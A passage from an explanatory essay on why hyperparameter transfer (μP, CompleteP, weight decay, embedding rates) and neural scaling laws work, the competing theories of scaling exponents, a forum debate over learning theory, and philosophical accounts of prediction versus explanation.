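| Change in a weight, as a share of its size | 1.6% | 9.1% | 0.28% |

The output starts at a size of about 1. Without rescaling, the first step changes it by eight times that amount, and training is likely to diverge. With μP the change is the same as in the narrow network.

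The usual parametrization already gives hidden weights a variance of 1/n, but it uses one learning rate for every layer, which causes problems because layers depend on width in different ways. The embedding layer is a lookup table and doesn't sum over n inputs, so under μP its rate stays the same at every width. If a developer cut the single rate to 1/32 of its value to keep a wide model's hidden layers stable, the embeddings would hardly change during training. The last layer, which turns hidden values into a score for each possible token, gets a rate proportional to 1/n and a starting variance of 1/n².

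μP also changes attention, the operation by which a transformer decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. It does this by multiplying two lists of d numbers together, term by term, and adding up the products. The usual practice is to divide the sum by √d, which is right for random lists. μP divides by d, on the grounds that training makes the lists line up.

### Frozen features and learned ones

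A developer could also stop a wide network from diverging by making its updates very small. The change in each hidden value would then shrink towards zero as the width grew. The network could still fit its training data, because its final output sums many hidden values, and tiny changes in all of them can add up to a large change in the output.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes a "lazy" regime in the limit of infinite width, where the parameters barely move during training and the network's internal representations, or features, stay as its random starting weights set them. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a much older method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity. In the "rich" regime, the features adapt to the task, so a network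 can often learn from fewer examples.

μP keeps an infinitely wide network in the rich regime. The word "maximal" in its name means that every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up. This matters for hyperparameter transfer because a practical small network does learn features, and its best learning rate is the one that suits feature learning. For plain gradient descent, Yang and colleagues note that cutting the single usual rate in proportion to width also gives a well-behaved infinite network. But the network is lazy, and settings from small networks don't carry over to it.

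Nothing in the calculation depends on what the training text says.

### Tuning a large model through a small one

To use μP, a developer sets up the large model according to μP's rules, tunes a smaller version (the proxy), and copies the proxy's settings to the large model. Yang and colleagues first compared this with ordinary tuning on a translation model of 40 million parameters. The compute needed for 5 trials on the full model was enough for 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. They repeated the search 25 times. The median score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 with direct tuning. When they copied settings without μP, training diverged.

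The largest test in "Tensor Programs V" used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Cutting the width to 256 gave a proxy with about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer. A random search for settings on the proxy used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. With the settings from that search, the large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 when it was retrained with OpenAI's original settings. Overall, it did about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

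This comparison somewhat favors μP, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They mistakenly used an older form of attention in their retrained baseline, and they had to train the μP model at higher precision than the baseline because of numerical problems. Either difference might explain some of the 0.05 nats. But the main claim doesn't depend on beating the baseline. Settings tested only on a 40-million-parameter model worked well on one with 6.7 billion parameters, and without a method like this a developer would have had to guess the larger model's settings.

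The learning rate, its schedule and the scale of the starting weights carry over from a small model to a large one, but not every setting does. Yang and colleagues did not expect transfer for settings that mainly prevent overfitting, because their best values depend on both model size and the amount of data. They included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, in this group. Weight decay later turned out to be central to the argument over why transfer works.

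Developers have adopted the idea widely. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) list several open models trained with variants of μP. They also say that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, they note, cites *Tensor Programs V*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI.

### Adding layers

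The calculation above covers width, but developers usually make a large model deeper as well. In a transformer, each block of layers adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network. Doubling the number of blocks, L, doubles the number of contributions, and μP does not adjust for this.

Researchers had considered dividing each contribution by √L or by L, a choice similar to the one for width. Dividing by √L is enough to keep the total stable at the start of training, when the contributions are random and partly cancel. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues for dividing by L. A block contains at least two sets of weights, one after the other. When training changes both, each change affects the output on its own, and the two also have a joint effect. If the developer divides by √L and adjusts the learning rate to match, the joint effect shrinks relative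 to the separate ones as 1/√L, so going from 2 layers to 128 reduces it to an eighth. The blocks of a very deep network become lazy in this sense, and settings from a shallow network no longer suit them. Dividing by L keeps the joint effect in proportion at any depth. Dey and colleagues call the resulting parametrization CompleteP.

Dey and colleagues tuned models with 2 layers and tested the settings on models with up to 128. The best learning rate and starting scale stayed the same only with CompleteP, although an earlier paper had argued that transfer across depth was impossible with any such division. They then trained models of 1.9 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. At the best shape, with 32 layers, CompleteP reached a loss of 2.286 and μP 2.302, a difference equivalent to saving 11.8% of the compute. The saving was 34.4% at 179 layers, but few developers would build that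 model, since both methods did better with 32 layers. These percentages are approximate because the curve used to convert losses into compute was fitted to only three points.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, derive another rule, in which the best learning rate falls as depth to the power −3/2, so doubling the depth would cut the rate to about 35% of its former value. Under CompleteP, the rate for hidden weights doesn't change with depth. Both rules can be right because they apply to different set-ups. Wu and colleagues' rule is for plain gradient descent in networks whose starting weights shrink with the square root of depth, while CompleteP is for AdamW, the version of Adam that includes weight decay. A team that used the learning rate from one rule with the network from the other would get a bad result.

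### Fitting a curve to the best rates

The main alternative to μP is to treat the best learning rate as something to forecast, like the loss. A team finds the best rate at several small sizes, fits a curve and extends it. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with mixture-of-experts models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on about 120 billion tokens. They obtained

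η = 38.46 × N^−0.222 × D^−0.351

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Doubling the size of the model lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%.

They compared the formula with μP in what they describe as the largest test of its kind. For μP, they searched seven learning rates and seven starting scales on a 2-billion-parameter proxy, and used published extensions of μP to allow for depth, weight decay and longer training. They then used each method to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the fitted learning rate led to clearly better scores than μP on MMLU and on CMMLU, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese.

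The result counts against μP as a complete recipe, but it is hard to say which part failed. Width alone is unlikely to be the problem, because the 12-billion-parameter model was only six times the size of the proxy, compared with 168 times in the GPT-3 test. The extensions to mixture-of-experts models and longer training are newer and less tested. Zhou and colleagues also held the learning rate constant after warmup, while most developers lower it before the end of a run.

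Fitting a curve to the best learning rate is similar to using μP, because a team can divide the rate by the curve to get a rescaled rate whose best value stays constant across model sizes. But μP gets its exponents from a calculation and needs a search on only one proxy model, whereas a fitted curve needs searches at several sizes and may fail outside the range of the fit.

### Why should the best rate settle before the loss does?

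Transfer is useful only when the proxy is wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's but its loss is still much worse. If its loss were about as good, nobody would need the large model. Yang and colleagues found such proxies easily but called their existence a theoretical puzzle. If μP keeps each step the same size at every width, the best learning rate plausibly stays the same too, but this doesn't necessarily follow.

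*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that the best rate settles in a simple case, deep linear networks trained by gradient descent. A linear network has layers but can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so its loss is a polynomial in the learning rate. The proof also keeps the first and last layers fixed at their random starting values, as *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) points out. Hayou's proof shows how fast the best rate settles only for the first training step. For later steps, it assumes that there is a single best rate and shows that this rate converges.

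The speed matters because a best learning rate that settles very slowly as models widen is no use to a developer. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how fast it must settle. Suppose that, as the width n grows, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to n^−a, and the gap between the best learning rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to n^−b. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error in the learning rate, so an error of n^−b raises the loss by about n^−2b. They proved that tuning a proxy eventually beats tuning the final model directly if 2b is greater than a, and otherwise has no such advantage.

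For example, if a = 1 and b = 1, making the proxy 16 times as wide divides the gap in its loss by 16 and the extra loss from its wrong learning rate by 256. If b = ½ instead, both fall by a factor of 16.

μP doesn't guarantee the good case. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network under μP on an artificial problem and found that the best learning rate hardly moved up to a width of 8,192, then jumped. A developer who had tuned a narrower proxy would have had no warning. So when transfer works well for language models, part of the reason must lie in the data and the way these models learn from it.

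Ghosh and colleagues suggest an explanation that divides the fall in loss during training into two parts. One comes from the few directions in each weight matrix along which an update reduces the loss most, and the other comes from all the remaining directions. In Llama-style language models, the leading directions produced most of the fall, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The contribution of the remaining directions grew with width, especially late in training. The leading directions mostly helped with easy examples, and the others with hard ones. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that the leading directions largely determine the best learning rate, which can therefore be found on a small model, while the remaining directions account for the lower loss of wider models. The evidence fits this conjecture, but nobody has proved it for a realistic network.

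### How much of the work does weight decay do?

The one-layer calculation assumed that each update lines up with the layer's inputs. Kosson and colleagues checked this in Llama-style models of different widths, the largest with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. At the start of training, updates lined up with the inputs much better than the existing weights did, by a factor that grew with √n, as μP assumes. But the factor soon fell to about 1 at every width and stayed there for most of the run.

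Batch size helps explain the fall. The calculation considered one training example, but each training step in the experiments averaged over about a million tokens, in layers with at most 6,144 inputs. When a batch is that large compared with the width, the other tokens' combined contribution to the update far outweighs that of any one token.

Once the factor is 1, a layer's output changes by about the same percentage as its weights. The weights should then change by the same percentage at each step in models of every width, but μP doesn't do this. In the table above, it changes the wide network's weights by 0.28% and the narrow network's by 1.6%.

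Weight decay can make up the difference. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where the developer chooses λ. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth that comes from the updates, and the weights settle at a size proportional to √(η/λ). Adam moves them by about η per step, so the relative change is proportional to

η / √(η/λ) = √(ηλ)

Suppose a developer makes a network 16 times as wide and divides η by 16, as μP prescribes. If λ stays the same, the relative change falls to a quarter. If the developer also multiplies λ by 16, the product ηλ stays the same, and so does the relative change. Several teams had already found by experiment that learning rates transferred well only when they adjusted weight decay this way. Kosson and colleagues pointed out that the adjustment works by cancelling μP's rescaling for most of the run.

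Before the weights settle, the lower learning rate still makes the updates smaller, so in their view μP mostly acts as an additional warmup. To test this, they removed μP's rescaling, started the widest model at a sixteenth of its learning rate and raised the rate exponentially. The best rate transferred well, although this warmup needed some tuning and was less stable at high rates. An ordinary linear warmup did not work as well, even when it lasted half the run.

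Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, give another reason to doubt that μP works for the reasons its theory gives. They studied hybrids that combine transformer layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward and need less computation on long inputs. State-space layers break the conditions on which μP's theory rests, and the models failed the standard check of a μP set-up, that the size of the internal values shouldn't change with width. Yet under μP the best learning rate was the same at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024 in all seven designs they tried, though the rates they tested were about a factor of three apart, so they would have missed a small drift. Under a rule that other researchers had derived for state-space layers, the best rate drifted in every design that contained those layers. They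 attribute much of μP's success here to Adam, which evens out the updates across very different kinds of layer.

Seo and colleagues found that removing weight decay changed the loss in their models by at most 0.4%. But their runs lasted only 2,000 steps, which they say is too short for weight decay to have its full effect, so this result doesn't contradict Kosson and colleagues.

### The embedding layer

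Kalra and Barkeshli tested which parts of μP mattered. Their version of the usual parametrization differed from μP in four ways: the learning rate of the embedding layer, the learning rate of the normalisation layers (which keep internal values at a steady size), the starting variance of the last layer, and the scaling of attention. They trained models with all 16 combinations of the usual and μP settings, at widths from 128 to 2,048, for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. For each combination, they tried many learning rates and eight strengths of weight decay.

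With the usual parametrization, the loss was noisy near the best learning rate, and a formula fitted across widths and learning rates had about three times as much error as with μP. Correcting only the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to match μP's results. Making the opposite change to μP, so that the embeddings learned more slowly as the model widened, brought the instability back. When Kalra and Barkeshli slowed the embeddings partway through a run, the model never fully recovered and ended with a loss 0.1 to 0.2 nats higher. The damage was greatest when they did this early. They were surprised that a layer that learns too slowly could destabilise the whole network, and they don't have a full explanation.

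Their baseline already reduced every layer's learning rate in proportion to width, so it included the 1/n rule for hidden layers. Their experiment therefore shows that once a developer has applied the 1/n rule, the most important remaining step is to exempt the embeddings from it. It doesn't show that the embedding rate is all that matters in μP. This is compatible with the findings about weight decay, because Kosson and colleagues kept the embedding rate constant across widths and varied the treatment of the other layers, which this experiment held fixed.

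The results of Zhou and colleagues are harder to reconcile with these findings. They searched for separate learning rates for the embeddings, the hidden layers and other parts of their models, and found no real gain over a single well-chosen rate. But the widths of their four models probably differed by less than a factor of two, so a mismatch that grows with width would have changed little across them. Kalra and Barkeshli covered a 16-fold range of widths, but used one random seed per configuration and no model much larger than 1 billion parameters.

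Transfer was less reliable when Kalra and Barkeshli trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to how developers train the models in a scaling law. μP's theory assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the network widens. At 20 tokens per parameter, with the depth and batch size fixed, the number of steps grows with the square of the width, so a model 8 times as wide trains for 64 times as many steps. When they set weight decay the way that had worked for runs of fixed length, the best learning rate drifted down as the models widened. Weakening the decay for wider models reduced the drift, but the loss then responded differently to the learning rate at each width. They leave the right rule for weight decay in this setting as an open problem.

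## Does anyone know why these regularities hold?

Researchers can explain these regularities only in part. The rules of μP follow from a calculation, although Kosson and colleagues found that its central assumption holds only early in training. Scaling laws have no agreed derivation. Simon and colleagues, who are more hopeful about theory than most, write that "we still do not know" why loss falls as a power law or what determines the exponent.

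There are several good candidate explanations. Each derives a power law from a simple picture of what a model learns, so observing that loss follows a power law doesn't show which is right. The exponent is a better test because the theories differ on what determines its value.

### Cutting the data into smaller regions

Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 measurements, also helped develop one of the earliest explanations, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021).

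We can treat each training example as a point in a space, with similar examples close together, and assume that the right prediction changes smoothly across the space. A model with N parameters can divide the space into about N regions and use a simple approximation in each. The loss then depends on how wide the regions are. Halving their width takes twice as many regions on a line, four times as many in a square, eight times as many in a cube, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions.

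If each region has width s, the space holds about N = s^−d of them. A straight-line approximation to a smooth curve misses by an amount proportional to s². The loss grows with the square of a small error, so it is proportional to s⁴. Substituting s = N^(−1/d) gives

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

More data helps in a similar way. A model has to fill in the gaps between its training examples, and the typical distance to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d).

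Here d is the number of independent ways examples can differ that matter for the prediction. It is much smaller than the number of ways two passages of text can differ, but it may still be large. That would explain why the power laws hold over such a wide range. If d is 53, halving the width of the regions takes 2^53, or about nine quadrillion, times as many parameters. The theory also explains why different architectures tend to have similar exponents, since d depends mostly on the data and the task.

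Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training "student" networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' final layer, and their estimates closely matched 4/α, where α is the exponent for model size.

The match failed for language models. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. The theory allows the loss to fall faster than N^(−4/d) if the data have some convenient structure, so this doesn't strictly refute it. But for 90 dimensions it then predicts only an exponent of at least about 0.044, which rules out very little. The comparison also used an exponent from a formula with no floor, while the theory describes how the loss approaches its floor. Chinchilla's formula does include a floor, but its exponent of 0.34 would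 imply only about 12 dimensions, which makes the mismatch worse.

Results for images were mixed. Bahri and colleagues found that merging categories, so that a network had fewer kinds of object to tell apart, left the exponent unchanged, while switching datasets or adding noise to the images changed it a lot. This makes sense if the exponent reflects the dimension of the inputs. But on standard image datasets, the exponent did not clearly follow the measured dimension.

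Other researchers have used the formula in reverse. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) starts from a fitted data exponent of about 0.54 and infers that the chemical data have a low dimension. With the usual constant of 4, the dimension would be about 7. The estimate may be useful, but it isn't evidence for the theory, because any exponent would have given some dimension.

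### Learning common skills first

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose that a network's knowledge comes in separate chunks, or "quanta". A chunk might be the rule for closing a bracket or the name of a country's capital. The network learns the chunks it needs most often first. If the frequencies of the chunks follow a power law, so does the loss.

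The derivation is short. Rank the skills from most to least common, and suppose that skill k is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive number. Suppose also that each missing skill adds the same amount to the loss whenever the text calls for it. A model that has learned the n most common skills still pays for all the rest:

remaining loss = c·[(n+1)^−(1+a) + (n+2)^−(1+a) + (n+3)^−(1+a) + …]

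where c is a constant. When n is large, this sum is very close to the area under the curve c·k^−(1+a) from n onwards, so

remaining loss ≈ (c/a)·n^−a

If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, the loss above the floor falls as N^−a. With a = 0.34, as in the Chinchilla formula, the model must learn about eight times as many skills to halve that loss, because the skills it hasn't learned are rarely needed.

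A similar argument covers data. Suppose a model learns a skill only after seeing it some fixed number of times. The number of times skill k appears in D tokens of text is roughly proportional to D·k^−(1+a), so the number of skills that appear often enough grows as D^(1/(1+a)). The remaining loss then falls as D^(−a/(1+a)), so the exponent for data should always be smaller than the exponent for model size.

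The published Chinchilla constants fit this fairly well. A size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.28. But the 2024 refit gave 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data, whereas the theory predicts 0.26 for data. The two exponents are equal in the simplified linear models that Bahri and colleagues analysed, which is much closer to the refit. Because the two fits favour different theories, we can't yet use the Chinchilla data to choose between them.

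Michaud and colleagues confirmed their prediction on toy datasets. They then used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills automatically, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law with an exponent matching the measured scaling law. Under their theory, a model could also acquire an ability suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly, because the average covers a huge number of small jumps.

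Power-law frequencies are common. Under Zipf's law, the second most frequent word in a language appears about half as often as the most frequent, the third about a third as often, and so on. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports a similar pattern in games of Connect Four and Pentago played by AlphaZero, a system that learns board games by playing against itself, where a few board positions come up very often and most come up rarely.

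The skills theory and the dimension theory may partly describe the same thing, one in terms of skills and the other in terms of patterns in the data. In their linear models, Bahri and colleagues rank statistical patterns in the data by strength. If the strength of pattern i is proportional to i^−(1+a), the loss falls with exponent a, as it does for skills. They also argue that when the data vary smoothly in d dimensions, a is proportional to 1/d.

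### Packing in too many features

Both derivations take a power law from somewhere in the data or the task. Two more recent results suggest that this isn't necessary.

One explanation involves superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has room to keep separate. A layer of width m can fit only m directions at right angles to each other. Large models have widths in the thousands but, as Anthropic's count showed, millions of features, so the features' directions must overlap. When one feature is active, the model also registers a faint false signal for those that overlap with it.

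This could produce a power law because the square of the overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m. At a width of 1,000 the typical overlap is about 0.03, and at 4,000 about 0.016. If the extra loss is proportional to the square of the interference, it falls as 1/m. This doesn't require any particular pattern in how often the features occur. According to Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that superposition can produce a power law when the features have none.

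The parameter count N grows with the depth times the square of the width m. If developers make models deeper in proportion to their width, N grows as m³, so a loss proportional to 1/m falls as N^(−1/3). This rough estimate is encouragingly close to Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, but if the depth stays fixed, the exponent is 1/2. A theory based on width alone also has trouble explaining why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape hardly matters. Their 6-layer network was nearly three times as wide as the 48-layer one and should have had much less interference, yet its loss was about the same. Its lack of depth may have cancelled the benefit of its width, but the two effects would have had to be about equal by coincidence.

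The other result comes from training on artificial data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) describe a popular suggestion that the loss inherits its power law from the data. They tested it with data such as random walks on graphs, in which each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current point. Cagnetta and colleagues summarise the result as power-law scaling even where the data had no explicit power law. Zipf's law may still explain the scaling of language models, but evidently something else can also produce power-law scaling.

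### Predicting an exponent from the text

To show that a theory explains an exponent, researchers must measure the quantities the exponent depends on, calculate the exponent from them, and only then compare the result with the loss of trained models. Cagnetta and colleagues did this for the exponent that relates loss to the amount of training data.

Their idea is that more data lets a model make use of words further back in the text. Words far apart are less strongly related than close ones, and with little data the model can't tell a weak relationship from chance. The argument has four steps:

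1. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−c.
2. With D tokens of training data, chance produces apparent correlations of a size proportional to 1/√D. The model can use a token n places back only if the real correlation is larger, so its useful range grows as n = D^(1/(2c)).
3. The next token becomes easier to predict as the model takes in more of the preceding text. The remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^−h.
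4. Putting the useful range into step 3, the loss above the floor falls as D^(−h/(2c)).

They measured c and h for TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, c | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Decay of uncertainty, h | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent, h/(2c) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
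| Useful range after 10 times more data | 3.7 times longer | 3.4 times longer |
| Loss above the floor after 10 times more data | 65% of its former value | 72% of its former value |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of this text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the margin of error, over most of the range tested. The theory also predicted how to rescale the learning curves for short and long stretches of context so that they would coincide, and they roughly did.

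This is the best result so far, because nothing in the formula was adjusted to fit the learning curves. It is still far from explaining a frontier model, since it covers only the case where data is the bottleneck and gives no exponent for model size or compute. The useful range in the experiments was a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. Correlations in WikiText also decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the part before that change. If the later part matters for larger models, the exponent could change as the data grows.

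An exponent is also only part of a forecast. The theory predicts β in the Chinchilla formula, but B and E still have to be measured. Two architectures could have the same exponent, yet one could need far more data to reach the same loss.

Simon and colleagues cite this work as recent progress but say that no framework can yet robustly predict exponents across realistic settings. They suspect that the architecture and optimiser may matter as well as the data.

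### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues expect a "learning mechanics", a theory of how networks change during training, which would predict averages and totals. Their argument doesn't depend on scaling exponents.

They offer five lines of evidence. The first is that researchers can solve simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network, for example, learns the strongest relationships in its data first, and realistic networks also often learn simple patterns before complex ones.

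Their second line concerns infinite limits, such as the infinitely wide networks behind μP. They suggest that real networks may roughly approximate infinite ones, as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. They say this would be proved wrong if finite size had a benefit that developers could not get in any other way.

Scaling laws belong to the third line, simple empirical laws, but another example in this group makes a better case for theory. It concerns sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves upwards around the network's current parameters. Imagine a valley with curvature s and a parameter at distance x from the bottom. One step of gradient descent moves it to

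x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)·x

If s is greater than 2/η, each step carries the parameter across the valley to a point further from the bottom than where it started. In experiments, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling, even though one would expect training to fail once the sharpness passed 2/η. Theorists later worked out that the overshooting itself pushes the network towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. They still can't explain quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. The cleanest version of the law also applies when each step uses all the training data, and no developer of a large language model trains that way.

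The fourth line is the theory of hyperparameters, whose best practical result is μP. The fifth is that very different systems often behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language and vision models become more similar as the models improve. Simon and colleagues see this as a sign that there is something simple to explain, though they note that the similarity of representations depends heavily on how one measures it.

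Their comparison with Kepler and Boyle is meant to show that sciences often begin with regularities that nobody can yet explain. Kepler worked out the shapes and timings of planetary orbits from observations, and Newton later derived them from gravity. Newton's theory also covered things Kepler's laws did not, such as how planets disturb one another's orbits. With a comparable theory of scaling laws, developers could work out how the constants change with the recipe, without fitting them again.

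The comparison is reasonable but selective, because scientists later explained all the laws that Simon and colleagues list. Accurate prediction over a limited range doesn't guarantee a deeper law. Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the spacing of the planets, fitted the planets known at the time and later Uranus, but it failed for Neptune and has no accepted derivation.

They answer the objection that theory is still far from explaining large language models by saying that "local theories" of small parts of the system are already useful. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters, new optimisers, and methods of tracing a model's output to the training examples that influenced it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks theory must explain everything before it is useful. But scaling laws are an odd example, since they are useful whether or not anyone can explain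 them.

### What has the theory been good for?

In April 2026, a writer using the name LawrenceC posted a critical review on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. LawrenceC thought that Simon and colleagues had argued more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful.

LawrenceC (2026) argues in *Quick Paper Review* that learning mechanics has so far mostly produced more learning mechanics, most of it explaining facts that experimenters already knew. LawrenceC accepts that μP is an exception, but says that people could have found such rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. LawrenceC adds that deep learning engineers report little use for the academic theories in their work on language models.

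The central rule of μP can be derived in a few lines of algebra, which supports the point about toy models. But developers had been training wide networks for years before anyone wrote those lines down, and the people who did were studying infinitely wide networks. Finding the rule may therefore have required the theory, even though the derivation looks easy now.

LawrenceC's other main criticism is that learning mechanics does not try to recover the algorithms that any particular network has learned, so it could not serve as a rigorous way to audit one. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They describe their theory as the physics of deep learning, and write that it would be too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself. They hope it will support mechanistic interpretability, for instance by helping researchers work out when a network's features correspond to directions, as many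 interpretability methods assume. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a theory that leaves out what a network has learned deserves to be called a scientific theory of deep learning.

LawrenceC partly retracted the review days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but after more reading saw that it grew out of earlier research at Google Brain on how signals pass through random networks. Researchers in at least one tradition had therefore built on each other's results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. A stronger theory would explain why large networks generalise, why certain architectures work and which features a network will learn, and LawrenceC still considered such a theory "far from established".

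### Is the missing theory about the data?

One commenter on the review argued that the theory's limited success instead suggests that most of what needs explaining is in the data. In the commenter's view, the mathematics of deep learning is now sophisticated but still explains little about the best language models. If the mathematics were cruder, its failure would be weaker evidence, because the mathematics itself might be at fault.

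The commenter compared this with physics, where almost any substance behaves like a gas under the right conditions, but the strength of a piece of metal depends on its details. Learning theory, on this view, has explained the gas-like properties of networks. Their intelligence depends on how they generalise, which must reflect some structure that their training text shares with new tasks. Nobody can yet describe this structure well. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but researchers who could only score attempts at each task would have no principled way to predict that.

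LawrenceC gave three replies. First, the field had known for a decade that any explanation of why networks generalise must refer to what they are learning. Experiments in 2016 showed that a network can memorise images with randomly assigned labels, while the same kind of network generalises well when the labels are correct. Second, simpler work had achieved more. Toy models of superposition led to interpretability tools that at least one leading AI company uses in production. Third, if theories of learning have had so little practical use, there is no obvious reason to expect more from a theory of data, or even to assume that an adequate explanation exists.

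The reviewer also pointed out that data can't be the full explanation, because "a rock can't generalize from any amount of pretraining". The learner has to be suited to the data. Simon and colleagues likewise say the field needs both theories, and list a theory of natural data among their open problems.

Cagnetta and colleagues' result partly supports both sides. Their exponent comes from two statistics of the text, and it held for models with different architectures, as the commenter might have hoped. But the derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context the data reveals, and they expect shallow networks and kernel methods not to do so on the same text. Their work also doesn't yet answer the objection about usefulness. There are far too many possible passages to measure h by counting, so they estimated it from the model they had trained on the most data. A developer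 who did the same would have to pay for the largest training run before predicting the curve.

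## When does being able to predict something count as understanding it?

Scaling laws predict well, although there is no agreed derivation of them. Philosophers of science have long asked whether predicting something amounts to understanding it, and in the mid-twentieth century their usual answer was close to yes. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued that explanation and prediction have the same structure. On their account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and prior conditions.

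In their first example, a thermometer is plunged into hot water, and its mercury drops briefly before rising. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms up and expands more than the glass did. Anyone who knew how glass and mercury respond to heat could have worked this out in advance. The same deduction is a prediction if made before the event and an explanation if made afterward.

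Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. The explanation that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed is incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. They thought explanation was important because this predictive power lets people anticipate events and, to some extent, control them.

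A scaling law fits this pattern. If the Chinchilla formula is the law, and Chinchilla's size and training data are the conditions, its predicted loss follows. This would explain Chinchilla's loss, provided the formula counts as a law. Hempel admitted that he had no satisfactory test for that, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates the contrast he had in mind between laws and accidental generalizations. It is a law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure, but if every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald, that is an accident and doesn't explain why any one of them was bald. A formula that was fitted to over 400 models and gives sensible predictions for larger ones looks much more like the gas law.

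### The flagpole and the barometer

Deducing a fact from a law doesn't always explain it. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow must be about 11.9 metres long, and this explains its length. One can also use the same law to deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

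The Chinchilla formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate a model's size from its loss and number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, this gives about 70 billion parameters, but the model has that many because DeepMind chose the number.

A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that the storm would come even if someone destroyed every barometer. Forecasting loss by date is similar, because changes in compute and methods lower the loss, not the passing of time.

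A theory can also partly explain something without predicting it accurately. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of PAC bounds, theorems that limit how much worse a system can do on new examples than on its training examples. The limits are too loose to forecast a network's error, but they help explain why networks often do better on new examples after training on more data.

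### Balmer's formula

Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, called lines, and by the 1880s Anders Ångström had measured four of them very exactly. In 1885 Johann Jakob Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula that fitted all four. As Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, explains, he was looking for a common factor that stood in a simple numerical relation to the wavelengths. He found

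λ = 3645.6 × m² / (m² − 4)

where λ is the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and m is 3, 4, 5 or 6. For the red line, m is 3:

λ = 3645.6 × 9/5 = 6562.08

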